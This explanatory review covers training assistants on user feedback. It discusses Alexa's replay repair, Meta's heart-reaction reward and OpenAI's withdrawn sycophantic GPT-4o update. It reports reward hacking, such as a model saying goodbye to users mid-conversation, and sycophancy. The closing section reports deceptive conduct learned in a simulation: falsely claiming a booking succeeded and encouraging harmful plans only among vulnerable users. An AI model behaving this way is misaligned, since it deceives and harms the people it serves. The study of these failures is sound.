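Here *r*′ is the reset reward, π₀ is the current policy, π_θ is the new one, and η is the stored samples' share of the combined loss.

The noise changes each feature *j* of the hidden representation:

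$$\bar{x}'_j = \bar{x}_j + \lambda c, \qquad c \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

The random number *c* comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ sets the strength of the noise. Training with noise requires the policy to give the right answer for a whole region around each sample. Without it, the policy could memorise the exact features of "play fan noise" and still switch on the fan for "play some fan noise". Ahuja and colleagues found that training without noise generalised poorly to stored samples the policy had not trained on. Too much noise could blur the difference between "put on fan sounds" and "turn on the fan".

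They chose these settings by trial:

| Setting | Values tried | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stored samples' share of the loss, η | 0.02, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Noise strength, λ | 0, 0.05, 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
| Stored samples per processor and step, α | 2, 5, 10 | 5 |
| Noisy copies of each sample, β | 1, 20, 50 | 20 |

With a share of 0.2, about 33 stored samples account for 20% of the loss and 67.5 million logged requests account for the other 80%, so one stored sample counts about 500,000 times as much as one logged request. If training makes eight passes through the log, as it did for the baseline policy, the policy is trained on each logged request eight times and on about 1.6 million noisy copies of each stored sample.

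Once the policy gives the wanted action in a stored sample a probability close to 1, further training on that sample changes very little, and the policy then learns mostly from the logged requests. The stored samples therefore don't necessarily control a fifth of the policy's behaviour.

### Why the lowest reward must be negative

Resetting the rewards is supposed to discourage the defective action in each regression sample. Under the published loss, this works only if the lowest possible reward is below zero.

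Training adjusts the policy according to the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that each record calls for. For one stored sample, the gradient of the loss is

$$-\,\frac{r'}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,\nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid x)$$

The reward multiplies every other term in the gradient, as in the general IPS gradient in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues, 2024). If the reward is 0, the gradient is 0, and the sample doesn't change the policy however often training repeats it. If the lowest reward were above zero, for example on a scale from 1 to 5, replaying the sample would make the defective action more likely.

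In the previous section's invented case, Alexa switches on a ceiling fan when someone says "play fan noise". Suppose the current policy gives home automation a probability of 0.9 and sleep sounds 0.1. The policy's network gives each action a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The table shows how strongly one sample with this wording would push down the score for home automation at a point in training when the new policy's probabilities match the current policy's.

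| Stored sample | Reset reward | Push against home automation |
|---|---|---|
| Regression (home automation) | 0 | 0 |
| Regression (home automation) | −1 | 0.1 |
| Progression (sleep sounds) | 1 | 0.9 |

Even with a negative reward, the regression sample has a much weaker effect than the progression sample. The loss divides by the current policy's probability of the stored action, which is 0.9 for home automation and 0.1 for sleep sounds. The new policy starts from random weights, so the size of both pushes changes during training, but with only these two actions the progression sample's push is always nine times as strong. The higher the probability the current policy gives to the wrong action, the weaker the regression sample is by comparison. With probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, the progression sample's push would be 999 times as strong.

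Ahuja and colleagues do not state the reward scale. Kachuee and colleagues, whose routing model they extended, list what goes into the reward but give no scale either. The published averages of 88% to 90% don't show the scale, because Amazon normalised them.

Amazon may also have trained with a different loss, since Ahuja and colleagues present IPS only as an example. One alternative that avoids the problem is self-normalised IPS, which divides by the sum of the weights. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues show that its gradient depends on the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward has no effect. A reward of 0 therefore still counts against an action if other records earned more. With ordinary IPS, engineers could get a similar result by first subtracting a constant from every reward. On a scale from 0 to 1, subtracting 0.5 would give regression samples a reward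 of −0.5 and progression samples 0.5.

The choice of constant has other effects in language models, whose training usually uses the logarithm of a probability. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the probability of a bad answer until the model becomes unstable. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), raising all the rewards until none is negative restores stability, but the model then stops learning from its failures. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that raising the rewards also acts like a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the data. The published Alexa loss uses the probability itself, which cannot fall below zero, so negative rewards are less dangerous there.

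We cannot tell from the results which scale Amazon used. Many regression samples passed after training, but training on the progression samples from the same reports could have caused this on its own. Making sleep sounds more likely for "put on fan sounds" probably also makes them more likely for "play fan noise", and home automation must then become less likely. Training on regression samples alone would show whether they have any effect, but the paper reports no such test.

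### The experiments

The researchers used 75% of about 90 million logged requests for training, 12.5% for validation and 12.5% for testing. They also had about 50 stored samples from 10 to 15 reported defects, split roughly equally between regressions and progressions. They added two thirds of these samples to the training data and held out the rest. They trained each version of the policy four times with different random starting points, and each run took 14 to 16 hours.

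Their main measure was the remediation percentage:

$$\frac{\text{failures before} - \text{failures after}}{\text{failures before}} \times 100$$

"Before" refers to the baseline policy and "after" to the policy trained with replay. A sample that passed before and fails after counts against the result.

The new policy fixed an average of 70.0% of the training samples (71.42% of regressions and 66.6% of progressions) and handled the entire hold-out set correctly. From this, Ahuja and colleagues estimated that engineers could retire about 70% of the corresponding hot-fixes.

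To look for damage elsewhere, they compared the two policies on the logged test data:

| | Baseline | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Replication of the current policy | 98.31% ± 0.0005 | 98.31% ± 0.0071 |
| Estimated reward | 89.55% ± 0.0005 | 89.56% ± 0.0052 |

In an A/B test on live traffic, the average reward was 87.81% with the baseline and 87.80% with replay, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.4).

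### How many defects the training repaired

The paper does not give the counts behind these percentages, but they probably describe about ten samples. The simplest fractions that match are 5 of 7 regressions and 2 of 3 progressions, or 7 of 10 overall. Twice those counts, 14 of 20 overall, would fit equally well.

If 7 of 10 is right, the baseline policy already handled about 23 of the 33 training samples correctly. A standard 95% confidence interval for the repair rate would be about 35% to 93%, assuming the samples are independent. Several came from the same incident, so the true uncertainty is greater.

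Three failures would also have remained after training, although the policy had seen each of those samples more than a million times. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain why. The weak push from regression samples could account for the two regressions but not the progression. Caps on the IPS weights might explain the progression, because they limit how strongly a sample can promote an action the current policy rarely chooses.

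The hold-out result is more encouraging because the policy had not trained on those samples, but there were only about 17 of them. If all 17 were independent and passed, a true failure rate of up to about 16% would still be compatible with the result. The paper doesn't report how many of them the baseline policy had failed. If the proportion was the same as in the training set, only about five needed repair, and a method that repairs 55% of defects would have a 5% chance of fixing all five.

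The hold-out result may also be somewhat too favourable, because the researchers may have used hold-out performance to choose their settings. They divided the stored samples into only two sets, with no separate one for that choice, and they mention looking at hold-out performance when they tested the noise.

Every incident also appeared in both the training set and the hold-out set. For example, "play fan noise" might be in the first and "put on fan sounds" in the second. This reasonably tests whether a repair covers other wordings of a known defect, which engineers need to know before removing a hot-fix, but it provides no evidence about new incidents. A broad hot-fix also catches a wider variety of requests than one or two hold-out samples per incident can represent, so engineers would need to test more of those requests before removing it.

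### Whether the repair caused damage elsewhere

A non-significant difference does not prove that the two policies are equally good, but the p-value gives a rough idea of how large a loss the live test could have missed. If it comes from an ordinary two-sided test, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.03 percentage points to a gain of about 0.01, which is good evidence against substantial harm to the average.

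The live test is weak evidence about small groups of users. If the reward were simply the share of satisfied users, a loss of 0.03 points over 40 million requests would mean about 12,000 additional failures, which could all affect a few rare requests. The test also measured only the overall reward, so it does not show whether users stopped running into the repaired defects.

The ± values in the offline results are two standard deviations across the four runs. With replay, this variation rose about 14-fold for replication, from 0.0005 to 0.0071, and about tenfold for estimated reward. Such a large increase is unlikely to be chance, even with only four runs. Replay made the outcome of training depend more on the random starting point, perhaps because so few samples have so much weight.

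The variation is still tiny, since 0.0071 percentage points is about 1 request in 14,000. But Amazon deploys one trained policy rather than the average of four, and two policies with the same overall replication rate may change different requests.

### The cost of choosing samples

Ahuja and colleagues name two limits of their method. Experts must choose the samples to add, which is expensive and not always reliable, and samples lose their relevance as skills and requests change. They also mention a small risk that experts will favour certain uses of Alexa, although they saw no sign of this.

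Outdated samples do more harm in training than in the check before deployment. Somebody notices when an outdated sample blocks an update, but one that remains in the training set trains the policy, without anyone noticing, to take an action that users no longer want. The sample is weighted so heavily that hundreds of thousands of logged requests might be needed to offset it.

Choosing examples is also a problem when repairing language models. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (2025) calls it a common and often overlooked bottleneck, whether the repair changes the whole model or only part of it.

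In July 2023, Ahuja and colleagues wrote that Alexa was using the method in production, but they did not report how many hot-fixes engineers had retired.

### Mixing repairs with old data

Alexa's policy trains on its ordinary log and the stored samples together, which helps preserve the rest of its behaviour. Engineers often repair a language model by training the finished model further on corrections alone. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses abilities that the new examples don't exercise.

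*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest later counterpart to Amazon's method. Its system uses a large language model to repair smaller models already in service. It sorts reported failures into types, tests whether each weakness is real, and builds a new training set. Corrected examples make up 40% to 60% of the set, "hard negatives" 25% to 35%, and old training data 10% to 20%. Hard negatives are requests that resemble a failure but need a different answer, as "turn on the fan" would be in the fan example.

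The system accepts a new model only if it gets at most two previously correct answers wrong on a separate test set. Sheng and Lu call such errors "negative flips". Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number because a percentage would allow more of them as the test set grew. In seven scenarios, their system improved performance or kept it steady, while simple retraining lowered it by up to 43 percentage points. The logs in those scenarios were synthetic, so the results may not hold for real users' reports.

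Several other experiments support mixing in old data:

- *RECALL* (2026) trained robots on examples of recovering from failures. With only the new examples, they forgot tasks they had already learned. With old data mixed in, they succeeded 95.6% of the time on those tasks, though only 49.2% of the time on the tasks that the new examples covered.
- *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) replayed just 2 old examples in each batch of 32. In one stress test this reduced the loss in accuracy from 36.1 points to 3.8, but in a harsher one it only reduced it from 72.9 to 39.6.
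- *InstructReplay* (2026) taught small language models new facts. Their written answers became much shorter and worse, while their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. Replaying about ten thousand general instructions, with answers the model had written before the training, prevented most of the damage.

*InstructReplay* also shows that a check can miss serious damage if it measures the wrong ability. The paper did not test whether replay preserves abilities missing from the replayed data, such as safe behaviour.

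*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a more general explanation of forgetting. Among models that had learned a new task equally well, those whose behaviour on the task had moved furthest from the original model's forgot the most. Reinforcement learning on a model's own current answers changed its behaviour less than training on supplied answers did. The finding supports limiting change, as Amazon's replication targets do. It also suggests a disadvantage of off-policy learning, which lacks this natural tendency to stay close to the original model.

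### Changing only a small part of the model

Engineers can also limit damage by changing only the parts of a model that produce an error. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a few dozen prompts that led language models to write toxic text about groups of people. The method finds the word at which a reply turns toxic and looks for acceptable alternatives to which the model also assigns a high probability. It then calculates a small change to the model's weights that makes one of these alternatives more likely than the toxic words. One version also requires the model's top choices to stay the same for a set of neutral prompts and for earlier repairs. Finally, the method regenerates the whole reply and undoes the change if the reply has become more toxic.

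On five models, this reduced the measured bias by 70% to 99.5% on 1,886 prompts not used in the repair. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by at most about 20%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same few prompts also reduced bias, but it raised perplexity by 407% to 29,620%, leaving the models barely able to write. Part of this damage came from training for too long. Stopping the fine-tuning of GPT-2 early reduced bias by 82.6% and raised perplexity by only 22.9%. On the same model, the better version of FORGE reduced bias by 94.1% and raised perplexity by 3.1%.

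FORGE's formal guarantees cover only the examples it repaired. Perplexity and Alexa's average reward are both averages, so either could fail to show that a repair broke a rare request.

In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) retrained only the parts of a model whose removal corrected its mistakes. For mathematical errors, they changed about 1.4% of the units they examined. Accuracy on problems the models had previously failed rose from 6.0% to 75.5%, and the repaired models kept an average of 99.4% of their performance on eight unrelated tests. On a standard set of school mathematics problems, the method scored only three percentage points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) also found less forgetting when it updated only the most relevant slots in a model's memory, but tested only the learning of facts.

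A repair must also survive later repairs, because defects keep arriving. This can be difficult, as shown by research on model editing, which directly changes the weights that store a particular fact. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 38.5% when the edited model answered questions without help. The earlier tests had supplied the correct words as the model generated its answer and cut off anything it added afterwards. After 1,000 edits in a row, the success rate was about 10%.

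Newer editing methods preserve a model's general language ability through more edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that four earlier methods destroyed most of this ability within about 4,000 edits, while its own method preserved much of it through all 20,877 edits in the test. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes another method that preserved it through 10,000 edits.

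### Storing corrections outside the model

Some systems leave the model unchanged and turn each correction into a rule. This avoids forgetting, but the model may not follow the rule. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with users' real corrections to coding agents, such as a request to delete temporary files before finishing. Agents that could retrieve past corrections from a memory system met only 42.5% of the requirements that applied. Giving them just the relevant rules raised this to 54.0%. The figure reached 70.1% when each rule also stated when it applied and a separate program checked whether the agent had followed it.

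TellOnce builds such rules and checks automatically from users' feedback. In later tests with simulated users, its violation rate was the lowest in all six combinations of model and task, though it still ranged from 12.6% to 68.8%. The agents completed their tasks about as well as before.

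## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Alexa's routing policy picks from a list of skills, so engineers can store a bad choice and train the policy to avoid it. But a chatbot composes its replies and may never write the same one twice. To learn from users' reactions, its operator needs a way to score replies that nobody has reacted to yet. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from Meta AI, its general chat assistant.

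People use Meta AI for advice, personal writing, role-play and company as well as for facts. Many of these conversations have no single right answer, unlike a request for a song, which an assistant can send to the right application. The case therefore tests whether signs of satisfaction make a good reward, but offers no evidence about routing requests.

### Why weighting fails for free text

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) computes the weight of a written reply from its tokens, which are words or word fragments. It divides each token's probability under the new model by its probability under the old model, then multiplies these ratios together. If the new model gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability 10% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. If each probability is 10% lower, the weight is about 0.00003.

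According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance of such weights grows exponentially with reply length, which makes plain IPS impractical. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) compared a model's probabilities for answers to competition mathematics problems with and without feedback on a first attempt. The natural logarithm of the weight averaged 142, which corresponds to a weight above 10⁶¹.

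*Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) proposes a remedy, which is to pool the evidence from similar sentences. Meta used what *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) calls a direct method. It trained a reward model on logged reactions to predict how users would react to any reply. The language model then wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. Unlike the doubly robust method, Meta's training did not correct the reward model's errors, so the language model could learn to exploit them.

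### Choosing the heart

Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to whether users came back. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart, because users have to press and hold a message to add one, but with Meta's traffic that was still enough to train on.

The researchers also tested whether users' reactions on their first day were linked to retention, measured as being active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts each person had sent. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds.

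This is only a correlation, since someone who already likes the assistant is more likely both to send hearts and to come back. Ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of 0.1% of messages. Meta's largest later gain, to 0.128%, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%, even if hearts caused people to return. Han and colleagues report no retention figures from their live test.

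### The reward model

The training set contained one million replies. The researchers included 100,000 with a heart, a far higher share than occurs naturally. Each example consisted of up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message, the reply, and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. A 0 is weak evidence of dislike, because most users never react.

A small version of Meta's Llama 3 learned to predict whether a reply would get a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, its AUROC was 0.85, which means it would rank a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time.

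Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, so only a difference between the replies can explain the preference. Hearts come from separate conversations, and a user who gives one may be reacting to an earlier answer. Han and colleagues tested the effect of training without pairs by splitting up the pairs in a public dataset from Anthropic, and accuracy fell by only 3%. But annotators had compared both replies before the split, so each label still reflected the quality of the reply, whereas a heart may not.

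When the researchers read the data, they found hearts on encouraging messages, friendly endings and answers that seemed correct. The reward model gave high scores to emotional language and farewells, but was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that the reward model would probably improve only tone or style.

### Three rewards at once

Han and colleagues then trained a larger Llama 3 model with three reward models. Two had learned from expert annotators' judgments of helpfulness and safety, and the third predicted heart reactions. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the language model wrote four replies, and training favoured the highest-scoring one. As in Microsoft's support agent, a penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point.

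Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so the largest heart weight cut helpfulness's share of the total from 70% to 54%.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
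| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

With a million prompts per model, the baseline would have received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate model 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 1% to 19% for the moderate model and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many hearts, so the true uncertainty is greater. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The replies were about as long as before, but more cheerful.

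The helpfulness score has no natural zero, so its 16% fall in the aggressive model is hard to interpret. If the scores use the standard scale for such models, a gap of 0.25 means that the helpfulness model would pick the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by about 14 per thousand test prompts in the moderate model, and tripling the weight on hearts did not increase violations further. The researchers do not say how many prompts they used, so part of the rise may be due to chance. They write in their summary that helpfulness and safety held up, which is too generous to the aggressive model.

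### Learning to say goodbye

Users often add a heart to close a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The reward model therefore gave farewells high scores, and the language model began saying goodbye to users who had not finished talking. One high-scoring reply to a greeting said hello, told the user it had been nice chatting, and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive model said goodbye repeatedly.

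Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only in the aggressive model. But "bye" became nearly three times as common in the moderate model too, and both models asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The separate prompt sets may have contributed to these changes, because the helpfulness model did not score replies to the heart prompts. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply's helpfulness score is also high.

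Another team at Meta later found similar problems with thumbs-up reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the chat model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and the researchers link this bias to the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users also gave the thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to the clarifying questions before it, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions. The mix of positive and negative reactions also varied by type of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could score the type of conversation instead of the reply.

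Nie and colleagues decided that such models were unsuitable as a direct reward. They used predictions of a thumbs-up, and of whether the user would continue the conversation, only to help choose replies for the training data.

### Why proper refusals score badly

Users rarely send a heart when an assistant declines a request, even when the refusal is correct. The reward model therefore gave low scores to some correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to remove the misleading examples with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They kept the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

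The paper does not explain why filtering helped so little. A likely reason is that filtering only removes examples. Deleting a harmful reply that received a heart, or a good refusal that received none, does not add any refusals with hearts, so the reward model still learns that hearts go to replies that comply.

Correcting labels can have a much larger effect. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 186,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and used each follow-up message to judge the user's satisfaction. They used another language model to find complaints about justified refusals, and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the data. This removed most of the reward model's bias against refusals, raising accuracy on sensitive prompts that called for a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But it also introduced a smaller bias toward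 refusals, lowering accuracy on harmless prompts that called for an answer from 97.0% to 72.0%.

Experiments confirm that people dislike refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), direct refusals drew the most negative reactions of any refusal strategy, and partial answers drew the least negative. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated true answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals. They were most satisfied with true answers and least satisfied with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. A reward based on satisfaction would therefore favour making something up over admitting ignorance, even if users noticed the error. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent.

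This bias may be hard to see in overall figures. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found refusals in fewer than 3% of replies in two public datasets, at about the same rate whether the user's feedback was positive or negative.

### Adding rewards or multiplying them

Han and colleagues found that predicted hearts tended to rise with helpfulness and fall with safety. Because they combined the three rewards by simple weighting, a large enough gain in predicted hearts could outweigh a loss in safety during training.

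Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, multiply instead. Their model writes answers for the search function of RedNote, a Chinese social platform. Apart from a small adjustment that keeps the calculation stable, its reward is

$$R = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_m)^{1/m} \times U$$

Each *s* is a score from 0 to 1 on a basic requirement, such as factual grounding, and *U* is a weighted average of scores for qualities such as conciseness.

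Suppose a charming but false reply scores 0.05 for factual grounding, 1 on two other requirements and 0.95 for *U*. A plain, true reply scores 1 on all three requirements and 0.6 for *U*. If the reward is half the average requirement score plus half of *U*, the false reply wins by 0.82 to 0.80. If the reward is the geometric mean of the requirement scores multiplied by *U*, the false reply loses by 0.35 to 0.60.

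This protection weakens as the number of requirements grows. With ten requirements, a single score of 0.05 lowers the first factor only to 0.74, and the false reply wins again, by 0.70 to 0.60. Using the lowest score instead of the geometric average would prevent this. In a live test, Wu and colleagues' model reduced repeat searches by 2.81% compared with the existing system, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of multiplying.

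### Can the score gate releases?

Han and colleagues also checked their reward model against ten versions of the assistant that had not trained directly on hearts. They averaged its scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between these averages and the changes in hearts in live A/B tests. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. This is much firmer evidence than Alexa's correlation of 0.89, which came from four policies. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block the release of any version that would earn fewer hearts.

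This is reasonable for predicting hearts, but hearts are a much narrower measure than satisfaction. The aggressive model had the highest predicted score of the three, so it would have passed such a gate most easily, even though it was the least helpful and the most prone to saying goodbye. Han and colleagues accept that the score needs separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety, because by itself it mainly measures positive tone.

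A reward model may also become less reliable once a language model trains against it. In version 12 of Meta's AI characters, a reward model for user conversations scored the new replies above the old ones 70.7% of the time, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, for conversations with internal testers, scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues then capped the acceptable rate at 65%, and they now treat a large gap between the two models as a warning. These models learned from annotators' preferences instead of hearts, but they still show why a gate needs more than a minimum score, since version 12 would have passed one.

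The gate also needs retraining. One of Nie and colleagues' reward models, trained on data up to September 2024, agreed with annotators on 72.5% of test pairs from its newest batch. On the October batch, it agreed on only 57.2%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Harm that users approve of

People can mark down only the harm they notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had already acted against their own values, often because they expressed regret. The ratings apply to whole conversations and do not show how the same users would have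 rated a different reply.

A friendlier tone can also make a model less accurate. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five models to sound warmer, and the warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). This happened even though the rewriting instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) were to preserve every factual detail. Han and colleagues report no test of factual accuracy, so it is unclear whether training on hearts had the same effect.

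### Learning from what users write

Written feedback can teach a model more than tone. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes a method that learns from the content of follow-up messages. Training on 14,000 real conversations with this method improved the language model Qwen3-8B on all five tests. Its instruction-following score, for example, rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on one general test but lost 1.2 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from users' natural feedback, including on reasoning tasks. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, so they do not test an assistant that keeps learning from its own use.

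Peng and colleagues' reward model did best at telling correct answers from more attractively written wrong ones, an area where Meta's heart model was weak. It scored 69.7% on a test of this skill, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional reward model. The researchers attribute this to users' complaints about long, incorrect answers. With the same amount of data, feedback from ten times as many users produced a better reward model.

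## ChatGPT: the April 2025 update that was withdrawn

Meta discovered the side effects of training on hearts during an experiment, whereas OpenAI discovered those of a similar reward only after it had updated ChatGPT for all its users. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the following week. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

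### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. For the next two days OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

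Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. It also said that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

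### The cause, as OpenAI explained it

Like Meta, OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the reply, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined. It believed the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and so had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases,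 but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI often tests small changes separately before combining them, but changes that pass separately can fail together. In an invented example, a frank reply earns 0.20 more reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08. The frank reply still leads by 0.12 with any one change and by 0.04 with any two. With all three it trails by 0.04, so training starts to favour flattery.

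The thumbs ratings plausibly contributed to the problem, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much, because the company did not publish how it weighted its reward signals or a test that removed one change at a time. OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly. In the first, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as already used to teach its models. In the second, it presented the reward based on those ratings as new. OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before, but it did not explain how.

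### How the update passed its checks

The update looked good in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company later concluded that these tests were neither broad nor deep enough to catch sycophancy.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, a group that doesn't include someone who asks for advice while angry. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health. It had tests for deception and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

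None of the tests OpenAI required before deployment measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so good ratings, like a high predicted-heart score at Meta, were weak evidence that the update was sound.

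Expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", came closest to catching the problem. Some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

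OpenAI could have followed up the testers' concerns with a small targeted test. Blocking every update over a few testers' misgivings would leave a company releasing very little, but a test could have shown whether these concerns were justified. For example, OpenAI could have given both versions the same kinds of messages from angry or doubtful users and counted the replies that encouraged them. If the old version did so in 10% of cases and the new one in 20%, 200 conversations with each would usually have been enough to reveal the difference.

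### When the harmed users are satisfied

An earlier simulation had shown how training on user feedback can harm a small group of users while most see nothing wrong. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, whose reactions came from other language models. The researchers then trained it with KTO, a method that learns from individual replies marked good or bad, much like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

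They created about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences |
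| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. At first, all the simulated users rewarded it with their feedback. The researchers then changed the therapy-style setting so that only 2% of users did. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans only among the 2%, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could still target the 2% when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

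This is harder to detect than an Alexa update that breaks requests for one radio station, because the station's listeners lower average satisfaction slightly, whereas vulnerable users may raise it. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and frank advice satisfies 50% of them and 80% of everyone else. If the model starts encouraging the vulnerable users' harmful plans and 90% of those users approve, overall satisfaction rises from 79.4% to 80.2%. A larger A/B test would only make the operator more certain that the update was an improvement.

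Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not help much either. Even models trained only on feedback from exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model. When 2% of users were exploitable, there was no difference in scores.

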